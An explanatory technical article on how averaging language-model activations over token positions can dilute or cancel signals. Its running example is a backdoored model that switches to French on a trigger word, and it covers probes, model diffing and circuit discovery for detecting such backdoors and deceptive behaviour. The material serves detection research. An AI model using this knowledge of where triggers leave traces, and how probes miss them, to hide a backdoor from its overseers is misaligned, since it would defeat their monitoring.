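# What averaging over token positions hides in studies of language-model activations

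## Activations, token positions and the ways of averaging them

A large language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer, it computes an activation vector for each token, which is a list of usually several thousand numbers. Researchers use these vectors to detect deception or dangerous requests, to find out how further training changed a model, and to change what a model writes. A text of 500 tokens yields 500 vectors per layer, and many studies average them into one. Averaging is convenient and sometimes the right summary, but it can almost erase a signal that is present on only two or three tokens.

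Suppose someone has trained a model to answer in French whenever the nonsense word "zorvex" appears in the prompt, and in English otherwise. The model is given the prompt "Name a river that flows through Vienna. zorvex". Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the prompt into ten: *Name*, *a*, *river*, *that*, *flows*, *through*, *Vienna*, the full stop, *zor* and *vex*. A token's place in this list is its token position, so *Vienna* has position 7 and the nonsense word fills positions 9 and 10.

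### One vector for each layer and position

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Here $h_{l,t}$ denotes its value after layer $l$ at position $t$. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. This model would produce 320 such vectors for the ten-token prompt.

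A layer has two parts. Attention copies information from one position to another, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on each position alone. In models that generate text, attention is causal: at position $t$ it reads from positions 1 to $t$ and from no later one. Leaving out some rescaling, the two update rules, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out in similar form, are

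$$m_{l,t} = h_{l-1,t} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(h_{l-1,1},\dots,h_{l-1,t}), \qquad h_{l,t} = m_{l,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_l(m_{l,t}).$$

The activation at *Vienna* can therefore hold information about *river* and *flows* as well as about the word "Vienna" itself. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes this additional information as compressed and filtered.

### What a trigger can change

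The update rules put a hard limit on where the nonsense word can leave a trace. Before the first layer, the vector at position $t$ depends on token $t$ alone. Suppose that after some layer every vector depends only on the tokens up to its own position. The next layer builds its vector at position $t$ from vectors at positions 1 to $t$, none of which depends on a later token, so the new vector does not either. The same step applies at every layer, and $h_{l,t}$ is always a function of tokens 1 to $t$ and nothing else. (This fails for models such as BERT, whose attention runs in both directions.)

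So an activation that comes before a trigger cannot depend on it. If we run the example through the same model with and without *zorvex*, the vectors from *Name* to the full stop are identical at every layer, apart from rounding error. This assumes that the extra word does not change how the tokenizer splits the text before it. A trigger at the end of a prompt, called a suffix, can change activations only at the last few positions. Even in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, *zorvex* would change only the last two.

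When the trigger word moves to the front, as in "zorvex Name a river that flows through Vienna.", every token of the question comes after it, and all of their activations can change. Causality only rules out changes at positions before the trigger, so whether a prefix trigger leaves a trace across the whole text depends on how much the later positions attend to it. The prefix also shifts the question by two positions, so a fair comparison matches *Vienna* with *Vienna* instead of position 7 with position 7, and puts two harmless tokens in front of the other prompt.

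Published backdoors place their triggers at different positions in the prompt. When Kulumba and colleagues append a nine-token Latin phrase to English prompts, Gaperon-8B continues in French. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built one model whose trigger opens the user's message and another whose trigger appears randomly before or after the instruction. In the second model, the same trigger can affect nearly all positions in one prompt and only a few in another.

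Although a trigger added as a suffix to a user's message cannot change activations earlier in the prompt, it can change those at every later position. These positions include the formatting tokens that chat software adds after the message and the tokens of the model's reply.

### The tools

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a certain *trigger*. In the example, the behaviour is answering in French and the trigger is *zorvex*. Triggers do not have to be strings. Petrowitsch and colleagues also list the topic of a prompt and references to events after the model's training data ends. If any question about Vienna made the model answer in French, there would be no fixed trigger position to examine.

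A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations without changing the model. At position $t$, a linear probe computes the score $s_t = w \cdot h_{l,t} + b$, with weights $w$ and offset $b$ learned in training. A probe for the trigger should score *vex* high and *Vienna* low.

The usual measure of a probe is *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. With 100 triggered and 100 untriggered prompts there are 10,000 pairs, and if the triggered prompt scores higher in 9,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples higher than positive ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value does not guarantee that a threshold fixed in advance will work on new data.

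*Model diffing* compares a fine-tuned model with its base, the model it was trained from, to find what the fine-tuning changed. To compare activations, one runs both models on the same prompt and subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each position, $\delta_{l,t} = h^{\mathrm{ft}}_{l,t} - h^{\mathrm{base}}_{l,t}$. None of these differences has to be zero, because the causal argument above applies to two inputs to one model, and here the weights differ. The difference can be large at *Name*, eight tokens before the trigger, or in a prompt with no trigger.

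A *steering vector* is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations during generation to change what it writes. They often compute it by subtracting the mean activation on texts without a property from the mean activation on texts with it. They can measure the vector at some token positions and add it at others. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), for example, takes a vector from a single position and adds it at every position.

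A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that approximates an activation as a constant vector $b$ plus a weighted sum of learned feature directions, $h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$, with most of the strengths $a_i$ at zero. For the example prompt, it gives ten lists of active features, one per token. The SAE computes the strengths with a nonlinear function, so the strengths it gives for the averaged activation generally differ from the average of the strengths for the ten tokens.

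*Activation patching* means copying an activation from one run of the model into another, to measure how much that activation affects the output. For example, one could replace *zor* and *vex* with random noise, so that the model answers in English, and then paste in the original vector at position 10 after layer 12. If the model answers in French again, that vector was sufficient for the French answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses the term *sufficient* and also describes the opposite test, in which pasting a vector from the noisy run into the intact one shows whether the original was necessary. The term "clean" can mislead, because Kulumba and colleagues use it for the run with the working trigger, whereas Petrowitsch and colleagues use it for inputs without a trigger.

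### Why researchers pool

*Pooling* combines the vectors or scores of many positions into one. Researchers do this partly for practical reasons. Texts differ in length, but an ordinary classifier takes an input of fixed size. Labels also usually apply to whole texts. A data set records that a conversation is deceptive, but seldom the token at which it becomes so. Computing an AUROC over prompts also requires a single score for each prompt.

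Storage is the other practical constraint. In a model with the dimensions of Gaperon-8B, one token's activations at all layers take about 260 kilobytes at two bytes per number. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared pooling rules on 37,693 passages, most of them 300 to 500 tokens long, using three layers per model. At 260 kilobytes per token, keeping every layer and position for a corpus of that size would take roughly 4 terabytes, while keeping one mean per passage and layer would take about 10 gigabytes. Training directly on long texts also raised the cost more than tenfold in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), because of limits on memory bandwidth.

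Averaging also has a justification beyond convenience. Sarfati and colleagues argue that pooling recovers information that no single position retains. If a property shows only faintly at every token, it is hard to detect from one token's vector, which is a reason to average even when there is no practical need to.

### Four operations called averaging

Papers use "average" and "mean activation" for at least four different calculations. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the texts, and let $S_i$ be the set of $n_i$ token positions included from text $x_i$.

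**Over positions within a text.** This is *mean pooling* in the strict sense, and it yields one vector per text:

$$\bar h_l(x_i) = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t \in S_i} h_{l,t}(x_i).$$

If the set includes all ten positions, the example's mean combines two vectors that the trigger can change with eight that it cannot. A definition of the mean must therefore state the set. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) averages over the generated tokens and, by default, excludes the prompt. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, define a "detection mask" for each behaviour. In one deception example of 56 tokens, the mask keeps 7, all in the assistant's reply. The instructions before the reply contain the word "honest" or "deceptive", so a probe applied to them could pick up the label from that word.

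**Over texts at a fixed position.** This yields one vector per position:

$$\bar h_{l,t} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{l,t}(x_i).$$

Averaging over texts at a fixed position tends to cancel what is peculiar to single texts and keep what they share at that position. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averages the difference between two models' activations over 10,000 texts, separately at each of the first five positions. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that this takes little compute, because with causal attention only the first five tokens of each text have to go through the models. The difficulty is deciding which positions correspond across texts. Position 10 holds *vex* in the example but would fall in mid-sentence in a longer question. Counting from the end lines up triggers that are suffixes, and counting from the start lines up prefixes.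 If the trigger's position varies, one has to locate it in each text.

Some methods average over both token positions and texts. Agarwal's standard method for building a concept direction pools each passage into one vector, averages these vectors separately over 700 passages that show the concept and 700 that do not, and takes the difference between the two averages. When the pooling rule is the mean, each of those averages combines roughly 280,000 token vectors. One can average the text means, so that every text counts equally, or average all the tokens together, so that long texts count for more. With one text of 10 tokens and one of 990, the short text has half the weight under the first scheme and 1% under the second.

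**Over per-token scores.** Here the probe scores each token, and the average comes afterwards. Bajwa and Poesio call this mean pooling as well. For a linear probe with fixed weights the name does no harm, since

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (w \cdot h_t + b) = w \cdot \bar h + b.$$

The equality no longer holds if there is a nonlinear step between the activations and the final output. The mean-pooled MLP probes of Kramár and colleagues run a small network on every token and average its outputs. Feeding the averaged activation to the same network would generally give a different number. Even the sigmoid function, which turns a score into a probability, causes a difference. If *zor* and *vex* score 4 and the other eight tokens score −1, the mean score is 0, which gives a probability of 0.50, but the mean of the ten probabilities is 0.41. A probe trained on single tokens will also usually end up with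 different weights from one trained on text means. Scores take up less space than pooled vectors, with only one number per token, so it is practical to keep them all and look at them before averaging.

### The pooling rules

The mean is one of several rules. The table lists the four most common ones for $n$ positions and leaves the layer out of the notation.

| Rule | Pooled vector | Pooled score |
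|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t h_t$ | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t h_{t,k}$ for each coordinate $k$ | $\max_t s_t$ |
| Last token | $h_n$ | $s_n$ |
| Attention-weighted | $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$ | $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$ |

The weights in the last row are $\alpha_t = \exp(q \cdot h_t) / \sum_u \exp(q \cdot h_u)$, where training sets the vector $q$ together with the rest of the probe. The probe's attention is separate from the model's own. If $q$ is zero, all weights are equal and the rule is the mean. As $q$ grows longer, the weight concentrates on the position where $q \cdot h_t$ is largest, so training can produce anything between an even average and the choice of a single token.

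For a linear probe with fixed weights, the two columns agree in every row except the maximum. *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) defines max pooling on vectors, taking the maximum of each coordinate separately. The result can take its first number from *river* and its second from *vex*, and so match no activation that the model computed. It also depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with the matrices that read and write it, would not change the model's behaviour, but the rotation would change every coordinate-wise maximum. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) takes the maximum over scores instead. That maximum is the score of one identifiable token, and a rotation does not change it if the probe's weights rotate too. In a paper, "max pooling"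 may refer to either method.

Last-token pooling relies on causal attention, under which only the final position can draw on the whole input. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) therefore describes the vector at that position as a kind of summary. But a probe may not be able to read the earlier tokens' content from that vector, even though the final position had access to them. The result also depends on which token comes last. In the example, that token is *vex*. With the trigger in front it is the full stop, and inside a chat format it is a formatting token that the user never typed.

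## How an average loses a signal that sits on a few tokens

Suppose a linear probe already points in the right direction, so that a trigger raises the scores of the tokens it affects. In a text of $T$ tokens, the trigger raises $k$ scores by $s$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Every score also contains noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which we assume for now is independent across tokens. Real activations are more complicated, but this model is enough to work out how much an average loses.

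The $k$ affected tokens add $ks$ to the sum of the scores, so the mean rises by $ks/T$. The noise shrinks as well, though more slowly. Independent variances add, so the sum has variance $T\sigma^2$ and the mean has variance $T\sigma^2/T^2 = \sigma^2/T$. Dividing the rise by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the mean:

$$r = \frac{ks/T}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{ks}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}.$$

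If the trigger stays the same and the text around it becomes four times as long, the ratio halves.

A standard formula turns this ratio into an AUROC. For two normal distributions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$, the AUROC is $\Phi\big((\mu_1-\mu_0)/\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) gives a short proof. Texts with and without the trigger have the same noise here, so the AUROC is $\Phi(r/\sqrt{2})$.

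### Two worked cases

Suppose a text has 400 tokens and the trigger raises one of them by $5\sigma$. The signal is almost impossible to miss at that token, but in the mean the signal-to-noise ratio is only $5/\sqrt{400} = 0.25$, which gives an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. If the trigger instead shifts all 400 tokens by $0.25\sigma$, the ratio is $400 \times 0.25/20 = 5$ for the mean and only 0.25 for any single token.

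| Score used for each text | One token shifted by $5\sigma$ | All 400 tokens shifted by $0.25\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 0.57 | 0.9998 |
| One affected token | 0.9998 | 0.57 |
| Maximum over all tokens | 0.98 | 0.69 |

The maximum works well for the single strong token, even when its position is unknown. The highest of 400 pure-noise scores is usually close to $3\sigma$, so a token at $5\sigma$ nearly always exceeds it. A faint shift on every token raises the maximum by only $0.25\sigma$, which is less than the variation of about $0.4\sigma$ that noise alone causes from text to text. Hazenoot and colleagues note that the mean dilutes signals active in a few tokens, while the maximum is more sensitive to outliers. Kramár and colleagues chose a maximum for some of their probes to avoid this dilution in long contexts.

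Averaging weakens the signal much less in short texts. If *zor* and *vex* each score $5\sigma$ higher, the mean over the ten-token Vienna prompt has a ratio of 3.2 and an AUROC of 0.99. In a 1,000-token prompt, the same two tokens give an AUROC of 0.59. An analyst who tests a method on short prompts may therefore miss this problem.

A single token whose position is known has the ratio $s/\sigma$. The formula gives the mean the same ratio when $k = \sqrt{T}$. In a 400-token text, the mean is therefore better than one known token only when the signal covers more than 20 tokens.

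In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) studied positive examples that contain a fixed signal vector on a few randomly placed tokens, and negative examples that are pure noise. They proved that if the same ratio goes to zero as texts become very long, even the best linear classifier on the mean does no better than always guessing the more common label. With a fixed number of affected tokens, the shift has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ to avoid this. Giving the classifier a separate weight for every position does not help, because the signal's position changes from text to text.

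An attention-weighted average can detect the signal when the shift is slightly above $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln T}$, roughly the largest noise score. This threshold is $3.5\sigma$ for 400 tokens and $4.8\sigma$ for 100,000, while $\sqrt{T}$ grows from 20 to 316. The result applies to the best possible weights, which training may not find.

Ennadir and colleagues bound how far a pooled vector can move when the input changes by a given total amount. Apart from factors common to all the pooling rules, the bound falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the mean of $n$ tokens and does not shrink with $n$ for the last token. A concentrated signal moves the mean by less than the bound allows. A change of total size $\epsilon$ moves the mean by $\epsilon/\sqrt{n}$ if it is spread evenly over the token vectors, all in one direction, but by only $\epsilon/n$ if it is confined to one vector.

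### Noise that a whole text shares

The near-perfect result for the faint signal depends on independent noise. But the tokens of one text have a topic, an author and a format in common, and any of these can raise or lower all the scores together. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variance $\sigma^2$ that is common to every token of a text. The variance of the mean is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{T}\right).$$

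Longer texts reduce the second term but do not change the first. With $\rho = 0.1$ and 400 tokens, the standard deviation of the mean is $0.32\sigma$ instead of $0.05\sigma$, and the AUROC for the faint shift drops from 0.9998 to 0.71. A text of a million tokens would also give 0.71. The 400 tokens reduce the noise in the mean about as much as ten independent tokens would. The mean's AUROC for the single strong token also falls, from 0.57 to 0.51.

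There is good evidence that real activations contain such a shared part. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the average dot product between standardised activations at two positions a set distance apart. Independent tokens would give zero, but in five pretrained models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3-8B, the value levelled off above zero at long distances, and this plateau was higher in deeper layers. Shuffling the tokens of each text removed the effect of distance and left a component common to the whole text. That component corresponds to $\rho$ here, although it is an average over all directions in activation space, and a particular probe's direction may have more or less of it. In the same study, sparse-autoencoder features stayed active over longer runs of tokens in deeper layers, so the number of affected tokens $k$ may also depend on the layer.

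*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens explain up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation. This is weaker evidence for a shared offset, because the analysis allowed any weighted combination of the earlier activations, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions even 500 random directions would capture about 12% of evenly spread variance. The result does rule out treating tokens as independent. The paper also found that the correlations change with position in the text, so a single number $\rho$ cannot describe them.

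If the signal is on one token, an analyst can remove the noise that all the tokens share by subtracting the text's mean score from each token's score. In a 400-token text, the affected token loses only $1/400$ of its shift. If the signal is on every token, the subtraction removes the signal along with the noise. The analyst then has to compare the text with others, and needs more texts rather than longer ones, because the shared noise doesn't average out within a text.

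### Shifts that cancel

Suppose the trigger raises the score at *zor* by $5\sigma$ and lowers it at *vex* by $5\sigma$. The shifts cancel, so the mean gives an AUROC of 0.5 at any text length. This is worse than dilution, because averaging over enough texts can reveal a diluted shift but not a cancelled one, which is absent from every text's mean. Partial cancellation is harder to notice, since shifts of $+5\sigma$ and $-4\sigma$ leave a small positive remainder that looks like one weak signal.

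Shifts can also cancel across texts. If a trigger raises the score at position 10 in half of the prompts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average effect there is zero, even though the analyst kept every position separate. Shifts along different axes of activation space do not cancel. If *zor* moves the activation along one axis and *vex* along another, the mean vector contains both shifts, each divided by $T$.

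Averaging the squared scores avoids cancellation, provided the scores centre on zero when there is no trigger. In a 400-token text, the shifts of $+5\sigma$ and $-5\sigma$ then give an AUROC of about 0.88. But squaring makes faint signals harder to detect. The plain mean detects a shift of $0.25\sigma$ on all 400 tokens almost perfectly, while the mean of the squared scores gives an AUROC of only about 0.73.

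*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares the sum of squares, which is the basis of analysis of variance, with the largest absolute value. Among $T$ measurements with independent noise, the sum of squares is close to optimal when at least about $\sqrt{T}$ of them have shifted, and the largest absolute value is optimal when no more than about $T^{1/4}$ have. For 400 tokens, these limits are 20 tokens and four or five tokens. Between these limits, both methods can fail where a third, called higher criticism, works. Higher criticism checks at every threshold whether more scores exceed it than noise would produce. The results are for very large $T$, so they are a rough guide at 400 tokens.

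### Text length and format

A mean can also gain a signal unrelated to the property under study, because in many language models the first position has a few enormous activation values. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the special beginning-of-text token with the sixteenth token. The heavy attention that usually accompanies these values still appeared at the first position, and also appeared at the special token's new position. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports that, in a model that controls robots, a value at the beginning-of-text token is 1,049 to 3,784 times the median entry.

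Taking the mean over $T$ tokens divides such a value by $T$. Suppose one coordinate is 2,000 at the first token and 1 everywhere else. The Vienna prompt without the nonsense word has eight tokens and a mean of 251 in this coordinate. With *zorvex* it has ten tokens and a mean of 201. A probe trained on the means could separate the two prompts perfectly, even in a model with no backdoor. Varying the prompt lengths would blur the separation, but some of the difference would remain whenever one class is longer on average. The effect is also large for longer texts, where the mean falls from 41 at 50 tokens to 5 at 500.

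Formatting tokens cause a similar problem. If chat software adds the same 20 tokens to every message, they make up two thirds of a 30-token prompt but only 4% of a 500-token one. The mean activations of short prompts then resemble one another because of the formatting, whatever the users wrote.

Length also affects how precise a mean is. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026), a study of brain data, measured how much visual information adds to a prediction that already uses a description in words. It added about 0.24 when the text predictor came from one random draw of ten words, 0.12 when the predictor was the mean over eight such draws, and 0.08 when it used the full description. No draw was longer than ten words, so most of the change came from combining more text rather than from processing a longer passage at once. When a study compares long texts with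 short ones by their means, the means for the short texts are therefore noisier.

Length remains a confound even when a study reads only a single token. *LARFT* (2026), which presents a method for training models to follow length instructions, reports that a regression could recover the length of a Qwen2.5-7B response from the activation at its last token, even in shallow layers. Matching the lengths of the two classes deals with both this problem and the outlier at the first position, whereas leaving out the first position deals only with the outlier.

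### Which token carried the signal

The token scores (0, 0, 8, 0), (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) all have a mean of 2, and reordering the scores never changes the mean. A reader therefore can't tell from the mean alone whether the text had a strong trigger at one token or a mild tendency throughout, or where a trigger occurred. This is true even when the mean separates the classes perfectly.

The loss matters most when a researcher puts the average back into the model. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to reconstruct activations inside a robot-control model and then ran the model on the reconstructions. When the researchers reconstructed each token separately, the robot completed 314 of 480 tasks (65.4%). When they replaced the activations with a reconstruction of the mean, it completed 13 (2.7%). Reconstructing each token separately worked better in all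 16 combinations of four task groups, two layers and two sparsity settings. This is an extreme test because the replacement discards every difference between tokens. The study has no result on this model for a method that keeps those differences and changes only the mean.

Detection with a linear probe can avoid this loss by scoring each token before averaging. The mean of the token scores equals the score of the averaged activation, so this order gives the same average and keeps the individual scores. Bajwa and Poesio use this order, which also lets them draw heatmaps of the scores over the text.

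### Training on averages and training on tokens

That equality holds for fixed weights, but training on averages usually leads to different weights from training on single tokens. If the noise is normal with the same covariance $\Sigma$ in both classes, the best linear weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the class means. If all texts have the same length and every token inherits its text's label, averaging does not change $\Delta$. It does change $\Sigma$, because it reduces the noise specific to each token but keeps the noise that a text's tokens share.

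Suppose two coordinates each differ by 1 between classes on every token, in texts of 100 tokens. Coordinate A has independent token noise with variance 9. Coordinate B has independent token noise with variance 1, plus noise with variance 1 that is shared across the text. For single tokens, the total variances are 9 and 2, so the best probe gives B 4.5 times the weight of A. For text means, the variances are 0.09 and 1.01, so the best probe gives A about 11 times the weight of B. On text means, the probe trained on means has an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.80 for the probe trained on tokens. On single tokens, the probe trained on tokens does better, with 0.71 compared with 0.60. A probe that works well on averages can therefore be poor at locating the signal.

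A difference-of-means probe ignores $\Sigma$ and uses $\Delta$ as its direction, so with equal lengths the direction is the same either way. But the probe still has to estimate $\Delta$ from data, and dilution makes that much harder. The AUROC of 0.57 for the single strong token assumed that the probe already had the right direction. Barnfield and colleagues derive how well the weights match the true signal after one step of training on averages. When the classes are balanced, that step amounts to taking a difference of class means. Suppose there are 1,000 texts of 400 tokens, half of the texts contain the trigger, and each activation has 4,096 numbers with independent noise. If the trigger shifts a single token by $5\sigma$, their formula gives a cosine of 0.06 between the learned direction and the true one. Training on the affected token alone would give 0.78. With the learned directions,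 the AUROC on new texts is about 0.50 for the mean and still above 0.99 at the affected token.

### Contrast pairs: a measured case

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured the effect of averaging in a real study. They studied false agreement between language models that check each other's work, where two models both accept the same false claim. They tested 15 models on five data sets. For each claim they built a contrast pair, two prompts that each state the claim and ask whether it is true, with the answer "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. Their probes took as input the difference between the two prompts' activations at the final layer.

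The prompts differ only in their last token. Under causal attention, the activations at positions 1 to $L-1$ are therefore identical in the two prompts and drop out of the difference. For prompts of $L$ tokens this leaves

$$\bar h^{\text{yes}} - \bar h^{\text{no}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big(h_t^{\text{yes}} - h_t^{\text{no}}\big) = \frac{h_L^{\text{yes}} - h_L^{\text{no}}}{L}.$$

Mean pooling gives the last-token difference divided by the prompt length. On 5,030 short factual claims from the Geometry of Truth data set, the cosine between the mean-pooled and last-token differences was 0.99999, and the ratio of their sizes matched the prompt length with an average error of 0.002.

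In this case, the signal and the noise are both on the last token, and the mean divides both by $L$. The dilution formula does not apply, because the other positions contribute no noise. If all prompts had the same length, averaging would not change the ranking of the claims, and so would not change the AUROC. But the median prompt had 17 to 20 tokens in Geometry of Truth and 194 to 196 in IMDB, a set of film reviews. Suppose the last-token score is 20 for true claims and 10 for false ones. In 20-token prompts the averaged scores are 1 and 0.5, so a threshold of 0.75 separates them. In 200-token prompts they are 0.1 and 0.05, so every claim falls below that threshold.

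Such an offset from zero is realistic. The difference between "Yes" and "No" has a large component that is the same for all claims. In Geometry of Truth, Gorbett and colleagues found that this component is typically 1.7 times as large as the variation between claims. Dividing it by $L$ gives a value that depends only on prompt length.

Reading the last token instead of the mean raised the AUROC of the difference-of-means probes by 0.022 on average and did not change the AUROC of the logistic-regression probes. False agreement fell from 11.0% to 9.1% of false claims with the difference-of-means probes, and from 12.2% to 8.8% with the logistic ones. Comparing AUROC alone can miss such a drop, as it would with the logistic probes, because false agreement depends on where the threshold falls.

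On Geometry of Truth, the difference-of-means probes classified 66% of claims as true under mean pooling and 55% at the last token. A control with shuffled labels, which should score 0.5, averaged 0.474 under mean pooling and 0.498 at the last token.

Gorbett and colleagues say that the effects grow with claim length. This fits the result on Geometry of Truth, which has the shortest claims and where false agreement changed by less than one percentage point. It fits the longer data sets less well. The largest gain in AUROC was on RTE, a set of 277 sentence pairs, where false agreement fell by nine points with the difference-of-means probes. But RTE's median claim has 58 tokens, compared with 121 in BoolQ and 187 in IMDB. Variation in length within a data set, or the mismatch between training and test lengths, may matter more than length itself.

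The paper's main conclusions did not change with the choice of tokens. On every data set, false agreement was still more common than it would be if the models' errors were independent, and pairing models from different families still did little to reduce it.

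## Setting up an analysis that keeps token positions separate

In the contrast pairs of Gorbett and colleagues, only the last token could carry a signal, so the researchers knew where to look. An analyst who does not know this in advance can search position by position, in five steps:

1. Run the model on every text and save the activation at each token.
2. Choose a rule for which positions correspond across texts.
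3. Run the same analysis, such as training a probe, at every matched position and layer.
4. Correct the results for the number of positions and layers tried.
5. Confirm the positions that remain on texts that played no part in the search.

### Saving the activations

The model computes an activation for every token even when the analyst only wants the mean, so keeping positions separate does not make the model run any longer. The extra cost is mostly storage. Take 2,000 texts of 300 tokens and a model with 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per vector and two bytes per number:

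$$2{,}000 \times 300 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 157 \text{ GB}.$$

Saving one mean per text and layer would take 0.5 GB. Saving 50 matched positions per text takes 26 GB, or 6.6 GB with only every fourth layer. But an analyst who saves only 50 positions cannot change the matching rule later without rerunning the model. Saving every position and layer for a pilot of 100 texts, which takes about 8 GB, and using the pilot to choose the rule is therefore worth doing.

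### Matching positions across texts

Counting token positions from the start lines up shared prefixes, such as a system prompt, but only until the texts diverge. Positions also don't match across models, because different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. To compare models, *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) therefore fixes the text first and keeps only the samples whose length in tokens suits every model.

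**Counting from the end** aligns suffix triggers and the point just before a reply across texts. It works less well on generated text, because one reply may end with a full stop and another may be cut off at the length limit. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the last generated token as sensitive to end-of-sequence noise. Counting from either end also changes which texts are in the sample at each position. Only texts of at least 200 tokens have a position 200, so a probe may score differently there than at position 50 just because it sees different texts.

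**Chat-template tokens**, the formatting tokens around each message, are the same in every prompt. A probe on one of them cannot separate texts by the token itself, so whatever it detects must have come from earlier positions through attention. The model may never copy a property to those tokens, in which case the probe would miss it. Templates also differ between models, and base models usually have none.

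**Anchoring on the trigger or the answer** is the most precise method, but the analyst has to know which token to use. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* cites a 2025 comparison in which the token holding the exact answer gave the best results, and points out that finding this token requires the correct answer. Someone looking for an unknown backdoor similarly doesn't know which tokens form the trigger, though activation patching can help locate them.

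When the trigger is known, a probe at the position of *vex* can distinguish prompts with *zorvex* from prompts without it even in a model that has no backdoor, because the tokens at that position differ. It is fairer to compare activations at a later token that both prompts share, or to repeat the analysis on a model without the backdoor.

### Labelled spans

**Labelled spans** match parts of a text by their role. The main study of this method is *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* by Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025). It concerns circuits, the small parts of a model's network that account for its behaviour on one task. To find a circuit, researchers score every edge, meaning every connection between two components such as attention heads. The score estimates how much the output would change if the edge carried its value from a different prompt. Automatic methods usually add up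 an edge's scores over all positions before ranking the edges, which can go wrong in two ways:

| Edge | Scores | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 at one position, −9 at another | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| B | +1 at each of 30 positions | 30 | 30 | 1 |

Edge A has the largest effect at any single position, but it ranks far below edge B in the plain sum because A's two scores nearly cancel. Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation, but B still ranks first because its small scores add up over many positions.

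Haklay and colleagues measured both effects in GPT-2 small, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". They compared the top 1% of edges under different ways of combining the scores. Allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of these edges, while repeating one method on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%. Taking the largest absolute value instead of the sum of absolute values changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between subsets.

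Their own method scores each edge separately at each position, including the edges that carry information between positions through attention. To combine prompts of different lengths, it uses a *schema*, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole prompt. In prompts about how long an event lasted, for example, the *Subject* span may contain "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague", which takes more tokens, in another. The method adds up an edge's scores within each span and then averages over prompts, so positive and negative scores within a span can still cancel.

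The researchers used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. They removed every edge outside the circuit and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. On all three tasks, position-aware circuits needed far fewer edges for the same agreement with the full model. On a year-completion task, the difference was several orders of magnitude. They could run that task only on GPT-2 small, because the prompts end after the first two digits of a year, while Llama-3-8B splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token.

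Writing a schema by hand takes knowledge of the task, so they also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply schemas. It labelled 92% to 100% of prompts validly, with all spans in order and every token in exactly one span. Its labels agreed with a person's on 82% to 100% of spans. These figures come from the best of three runs; in one of the others, it labelled only 48% of prompts validly. When Claude also received a list of the tokens that most affected the target model's output, its schemas led to circuits about as faithful as those from human schemas. Without the list, it put all four digits of the starting year into one span, whereas the human schema separated the first two digits from the last two. Small circuits built on Claude's coarser schema were less faithful.

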